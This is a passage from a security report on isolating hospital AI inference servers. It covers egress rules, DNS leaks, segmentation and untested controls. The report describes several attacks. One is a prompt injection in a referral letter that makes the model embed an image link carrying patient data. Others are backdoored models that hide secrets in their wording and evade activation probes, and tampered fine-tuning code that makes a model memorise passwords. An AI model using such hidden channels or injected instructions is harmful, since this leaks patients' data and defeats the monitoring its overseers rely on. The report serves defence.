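Four of the five depend at least partly on controlling outgoing traffic. The list leaves out administrators, false answers, overload and ransomware. A hospital that copied the design would have to plan for those separately.

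The Bonn team also wrote automated tests and published them with the rest of the code. The tests try to ping public addresses and open secure web connections from inside the containers, and they pass only if these attempts fail. They also compare the firewall's rules with the expected ones, check which networks each container is attached to and which ports are open, and confirm that the proxy refuses outdated versions of TLS. Another test checks that the containers stop if a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible.

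Hospitals need to repeat such tests after installation because isolation can disappear without anyone editing a rule. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-54410* (2025) describes a flaw in Docker versions before 28.0.0. When firewalld, a common Linux firewall manager, reloaded its settings, Docker failed to restore the rules that kept container networks apart. Any container could then reach every port on containers in other networks on the same machine. Networks marked as internal stayed protected, so the middle zone of a design like Bonn's should have stayed isolated, but other zones could have been able to reach each other.

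### Five approvals

The Bonn team needed agreement from five parts of the hospital before it could process patient data that still contained names. The board of directors approved the funding and operation. The data protection officer asked for the 30-day limit on stored chats and an assessment of the data flows and safeguards. The information security officer required a live audit and a document on the architecture and access controls.

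The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that the hospital collected no usage statistics to monitor staff and that use remained voluntary. The first condition could conflict with the need to review logs for snooping. A hospital should agree with its works council in advance on when security staff may look up one person's activity and who has to approve it.

The compliance department classified the hospital as a deployer under the EU AI Act and required every user to take an AI literacy course. Staff who complete the course join a directory group, and Open WebUI rejects logins from anyone outside it. The course requirement is therefore another reason to keep the service's link to the directory, which is one of the exits an attacker might use.

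### How each attack fares

The table below runs the attacks from earlier sections through this network, assuming that every rule works as intended.

| Attack | Do egress rules stop it? | Does segmentation slow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A credential stealer in a downloaded model | Yes, it can't call home, though it still runs | Yes, it can reach few other systems |
| Bleeding Llama | Yes, the server can't push the stolen memory out | Yes, workstations can reach only the proxy |
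| A crafted video that takes over vLLM | Partly, since data can return in the server's reply | Yes, the attacker starts with few routes onward |
| An update with a hidden backdoor | Yes, the backdoor can't receive commands | Yes, for the same reason |
| Hidden instructions in a referral letter | Only if they try to send data out | No |
| An altered answer | No | No |
| A stolen clinician's session | No | Slightly, if the attacker has to be inside the hospital |
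| A curious administrator | No | Slightly, if all administration goes through one recorded machine |
| An overload | No | Slightly, because fewer machines can send requests |
| Ransomware already inside the AI zone | No, though they can stop it copying data out first | Yes, between zones but not within one |

The "yes" for a credential stealer covers only the server, not an office laptop with ordinary internet access.

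Segmentation probably protects the rest of the hospital more than the AI service. In this design, an attacker who takes over the inference server can't connect to the laboratory system or the ward workstations. If the hospital later connects the model to patient records, it has to open a route from the AI zone to the record system. A firewall on that route can check the address and port but can't distinguish a doctor's request from an attacker's request from the same account.

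An inference server usually runs Linux, while most other hospital computers run Windows, and engineers may treat the two as separate without making sure they are. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a 2024 red-team exercise at a US critical infrastructure organisation. According to GBHackers (2024), poor segmentation let the team move between the organisation's Linux and Windows systems. A file share or administrator password used on both can undo the separation.

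### The exits that have to stay open

Every permitted destination is also a possible exit, as Hugging Face was for the malicious models that JFrog found. A rule that permits a large cloud provider's address has the same problem, because the attacker may rent storage there too. Bonn avoids this by permitting only private addresses. *Towards a trustworthy, secure and reliable enclave for machine learning* (Schmidt, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach for a research system at University Hospital Essen. Researchers install their own software in a separate network segment, where a web proxy gives machines internet access for updates. Malware could try to use that proxy too. The Essen team reduced the possible harm by removing patients' identities before data entered the segment, but a service that writes patients' letters often can't do this.

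Commercial products may need more outgoing connections than a hospital expects. Cisco's *Secure AI Factory Case Study* (2026) describes an on-premises AI platform in an Atlanta laboratory. Its AI Defense component inspects prompts and answers locally but needs to connect to ten Cisco addresses. Seven are regional gateways; the system normally uses one and keeps the other six for failover. The remaining three addresses supply installation files, container images and updates. Cisco states that only policies and event data leave the site, never prompts. A hospital could remove the six spare gateways from its allowlist if it accepted an outage whenever the primary gateway failed.

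Monitoring links are easy to forget because they carry mostly numbers, such as GPU temperature. Cisco's platform sends those measurements to a cloud service, along with traces, which record how each request passes through the software. A trace can include the prompt if a developer has chosen to record it. The Bonn team runs its monitoring software on the same server as the model, so its monitoring doesn't need a cloud connection.

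The directory link is a narrower route for getting patient data out. An attacker who controls the chat application could encode patient text in searches for users who don't exist, but would need access to the directory's logs to read it. Bonn's fixed addresses and certificate check prevent the attacker from redirecting the link to a different server. An intruder would probably find the link more useful for guessing passwords or listing administrators' names.

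Data can also leave with a person. A supplier's engineer may copy log files to a USB stick, or an administrator may take home a laptop that holds a backup. An administrator's computer is a particular risk if it can reach both the server and the internet, because malware on it could download the chat database over the permitted connection and upload it elsewhere. The Essen system requires two-factor login and routes outside connections through a single machine, called a bastion host. A hospital could do the same for its administrators, keep email and web browsing off the machines they use for this work, and disable USB storage on the server.

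### Name lookups

Before a program contacts a website, it normally looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). The name it looks up can carry data. Suppose an attacker owns the domain attacker.example, and malware on the server looks up "smith-hiv-positive.attacker.example". The hospital's name server doesn't have the address, so it passes the query along, and the query reaches the attacker's name server without the malware ever connecting to the internet itself.

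A DNS name can have at most 253 characters, which leaves room for about 125 bytes of hidden data per lookup. A 2,000-character CT report would take 16 lookups. A 100 MB chat database would take about 800,000 lookups. An attentive network team should notice that many, although an attacker could spread them over months.

Docker's internal networks used to leak name lookups. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-29018* (2024) explains that some servers run a name-lookup program at an address that only the server itself can reach. Docker made lookups there on behalf of containers, which bypassed the restrictions on the containers' network. Docker's developers fixed the flaw in versions 26.0.0, 25.0.4 and 23.0.11.

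The Bonn design uses an internal Docker network of this kind. Nowak and colleagues describe firewall rules for traffic that the server forwards from containers. These rules would probably not have caught the lookups, because the server sent them itself. Their tests include ping and secure web connections but not DNS, so a hospital that copies the design should add a DNS test. An engineer can look up a random name under a domain the hospital owns, then check whether the query reached that domain's name server.

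BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found the same mistake in an Amazon cloud service for running AI-written code. The service let DNS queries out of a mode that Amazon had advertised as completely isolated, and the researchers used those queries to send commands into the sandbox and receive the results. Amazon had closed this route by 22 April 2026, about five weeks after BeyondTrust published its findings.

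An inference server rarely needs to look up public domain names, so the hospital can give it a short, fixed list of internal names and block every other lookup.

### Replies and web browsers

Firewalls normally let a server reply to connections that others start, since users would otherwise get no answers. An attacker who controls a ward workstation and takes over vLLM with a crafted video could therefore receive stolen text in the reply to their own request, and the server's egress rules would not apply. If the workstation has ordinary internet access, the attacker can then send the text out from there. The hospital therefore has to restrict workstations' outgoing traffic too, which is much harder because staff need the web.

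Data can also leave through the chat page. Many chat applications display images that the model links to in its answer. Suppose hidden instructions in a referral letter tell the model to add an image from the attacker's website, with the patient's name and diagnosis in the image's web address. The server can't fetch that image, but the radiologist's browser can, and its request delivers the data to the attacker. She may see only a tiny picture. The hospital can prevent this with a content security policy, a standard browser feature, that lets the chat page load images only from the hospital's own server. Ordinary links are also a risk if she clicks on them, so the application can remove those that lead outside the hospital.

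### Data hidden in ordinary text

A model can also be trained to hide data in the wording of its answers, so that anyone who sends an answer out of the hospital unknowingly sends the data too. This is a form of steganography, which means concealing a message inside something that looks harmless.

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes an altered model that summarises documents or drafts emails. In its scheme, odd-numbered tokens represent 1 and even-numbered tokens represent 0. To send the bits 0110, the model chooses an even token, two odd ones and another even one. Most sentences can continue in several natural ways, so the model can usually find a suitable token. To recover the bits, the attacker only has to read the text and check whether each token's number is odd or even.

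A four-letter secret is 32 bits long and takes 32 tokens to send. An altered 8-billion-parameter Llama model sent the whole secret correctly in about 87% of cases on questions it had seen in training, but only 56% on new ones. Combining three answers raised the accuracy to over 97%. People who judged single answers identified the altered model's output about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, often because of strange spelling or capital letters. These figures don't support Meier and colleagues' conclusion that such models can evade human detection very well. However, the people in the test knew that some answers were suspicious, which a busy doctor wouldn't know.

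A later paper, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026), made the method harder to detect by replacing odd and even numbers with a secret division of the vocabulary. A model represents each token as a point in a many-dimensional space, and a randomly chosen plane divides this space in two. Someone who doesn't know the plane can't easily tell which side a token is on. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the new version sent 19% of secrets correctly, up from 9% with the older scheme.

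Comparing the text's statistics with the original model's doesn't reveal the secret channel, because harmless fine-tuning changes the statistics too. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas instead examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. A simple program called a probe could read the secret from these numbers up to 33% more accurately in altered models than in unaltered ones.

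Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) defeated that defence about five months later. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, they trained five open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide the secret from probes as well. The models sent 58% to 79% of secrets correctly, and neither of the two probes detected them. The researchers then restored detection with prompts that used a fixed sentence and changed only the topic. This left the models so little freedom in their wording that they could no longer disguise the secret internally, and both probes detected all five. An attacker who knew about the new test could presumably train against it too.

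An attacker may be able to hide a message in a model's output without altering the weights. A model normally picks each word using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that the seed itself can carry a message, which the receiver recovers from the finished text. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not detect this. To choose the seed, the attacker would need control of the chat application, the serving software or an account that can set it.

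### How much could hidden text carry out?

At one bit per token, a 500-token letter could hide about 62 characters, enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (Rufail, Dash and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.20 bits per token for a scheme in which the receiver doesn't need to know the prompt. At that rate, the same letter would hide about 12 characters. Even at one bit per token, stealing a 100 MB chat database would take 1.6 million letters.

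The attacker also has to obtain the text unchanged. In the schemes that encode one bit per token, deleting a word near the beginning shifts every later bit, so a doctor who edits the first sentence may destroy the message. Meier and colleagues note that an attacker could add error correction, which would leave less room for the message.

A more basic obstacle is that a model has access only to the data in its prompt. A letter to a patient can contain hidden data about that patient, but the patient mostly knows it already. The risk is greater when the input is confidential and the output is not. For example, a researcher might paste patient notes into the model and publish the summary, or a clinic might send an insurer a letter that deliberately leaves out a psychiatric diagnosis. An application that puts a password in the system prompt would expose it in every answer.

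The experiments used short secrets, often with an obvious label such as "Secret:". Nobody has shown that a model can pick out the most valuable fact in a long patient record and hide it reliably. For most hospitals, hidden text is therefore a smaller risk than a forgotten DNS rule or an administrator's laptop. Installing the original developer's weights and checking their hash removes most of the risk from altered models.

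Output filters won't help much. In Cisco's laboratory, a filter meant to stop sensitive data caught text formatted like a US Social Security number but missed a password and an API key written out in full, because its list of patterns didn't include credentials. Data encoded in the choice of ordinary words would be even harder to detect.

Fine-tuning creates a slower way for data to leave the network. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes tampered model code that searches the training data for passwords and similar secrets while an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own machines. The code makes the model memorise these secrets, and the attacker later extracts them by querying the model. Cutting the training machine off from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the secrets leave the machine inside the model.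 The attacker must be able to query the finished model, which is easy if the hospital shares it with partners and harder if only staff can use it. Hospitals can block the attack by refusing models that come with their own code.

### Has anyone tested these controls against an attacker?

The Bonn pilot ran for one week in July 2025 with 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents. The busiest hour had 40 requests, and the server never handled more than two at once. The monitoring program detected no external connections, and the system passed all its automated tests. Users rated its stability a median of 10 out of 10.

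These results show that the controls ran without disrupting the service. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker could get past the controls, because there is no sign that anyone tried. Even if breaches happened once a fortnight on average, there would be about a 61% chance of none during a one-week pilot. The monitoring could also miss a leak through a permitted connection.

Users in the pilot did report model errors that no firewall could have prevented. Of the 16 radiologists who asked the model to write a conclusion from their findings, three reported at least one critical error, such as an invented or missing finding that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. None of the seven who used it to simplify reports did. These numbers are small and self-reported, but they suggest that the safety of the answers depends more on the task than on whether the server is isolated.

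Cisco's case study discloses more about what remains untested. It makes default-deny the standard for every group of AI programs, but lists two tests of it as pending. One would check that a new program cannot reach a model until someone permits it, and the other that an attempt to move from one program to another fails and leaves a log entry. Cisco had also not independently captured outgoing traffic to prove that no prompts left. A compromised program would have to cross five nested boundaries to send data to the internet, but the outer two were not yet enforced, and the edge firewall was installed but not configured.

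A hospital can ask any supplier for the results of tests like these. Permitted connections are easy to check because the service fails if they don't work. A missing restriction causes no complaints, so engineers have to look for it deliberately.

A stronger test would give skilled testers control of a program inside vLLM's container, plant a fictitious patient's record there, and ask them to get it out. Equipment outside the server should record the traffic, since the testers might take over the server's own monitoring. The testers should try the permitted connections, name lookups, IPv6 and the chat page, as well as a direct connection to the internet.

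Results from other sectors suggest that such a test would find weaknesses. In August 2026 CISA published the results of red-team exercises at two US critical infrastructure organisations. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, the red team eventually took complete control of the Windows domain at both, along with sensitive business systems. One organisation stopped the first intrusion within minutes, so the exercise continued on the assumption that the testers had already gained access. The other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Segmentation gives defenders more time to respond, but this helps only if someone acts on the alerts.

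### Benefits and costs in hospitals

There is little evidence of how much segmentation helps hospitals. Akamai, which sells segmentation software, reports that 90% of organisations have some segmentation but only 35% use microsegmentation, which sets rules for individual servers or programs instead of large zones. It also reports that enterprises with microsegmentation contain ransomware almost 22% faster, and almost 33% faster if their revenue exceeds $1 billion. Akamai's *Segmentation impact study healthcare and life sciences* surveyed 232 leaders in those two sectors.

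These figures come from a company with a product to sell. They also don't show that microsegmentation caused the faster response, because organisations that can afford it probably also have more security staff. A hospital could get better evidence by counting how many machines a test computer on a ward can reach before and after microsegmentation. This would measure exposure directly, but not the number of attacks prevented.

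The most detailed account from a health service describes what staff expected segmentation to do. In *Information Technology and Medical Technology Personnel´s Perception Regarding Segmentation of Medical Devices*, Johansson, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 staff in Region Skåne in southern Sweden, which employs about 34,000 people and had begun to segment its network after several security incidents. The staff expected segmentation to contain viruses and protect old devices that nobody could patch. One pointed out that the region could shut off an infected segment completely. That would be much better than taking every system offline, as the University of Mississippi Medical Center did.

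They also worried that old devices might need so many openings between segments that the benefit would disappear. They expected more paperwork, slower changes and higher costs. Suppliers didn't always know which ports their own products used, so staff would have to find out by trial and error. The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of zones. Twelve zones have 132 one-way connections between them, and someone has to decide what to permit on each.

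An AI service is easier to segment than a ward full of old equipment because it is new and has few, well-documented connections. A hospital can put it in its own zone without first reorganising the rest of the network. The work increases when departments want to connect equipment to it. If a radiology department wants the model to read images from 30 scanners, the hospital should let the AI zone contact the central image archive, which already receives those images, instead of opening 30 separate routes.

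For existing systems, engineers can first run the new rules in a mode that records what they would block without blocking it. A month of records will show most of the connections a device needs, but may miss one that it makes only every quarter or when another system fails. The records may also include an intruder's traffic, so someone has to find out what each connection is for before adding it to the allowlist. After the rules take effect, the hospital needs an engineer on call who can open a route quickly if a clinical device stops working. Every emergency exception needs an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent.

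HHS's proposed Security Rule would require hospitals to segment their networks, although a specialist quoted by TechTarget doubts that the rule will take effect exactly as written.
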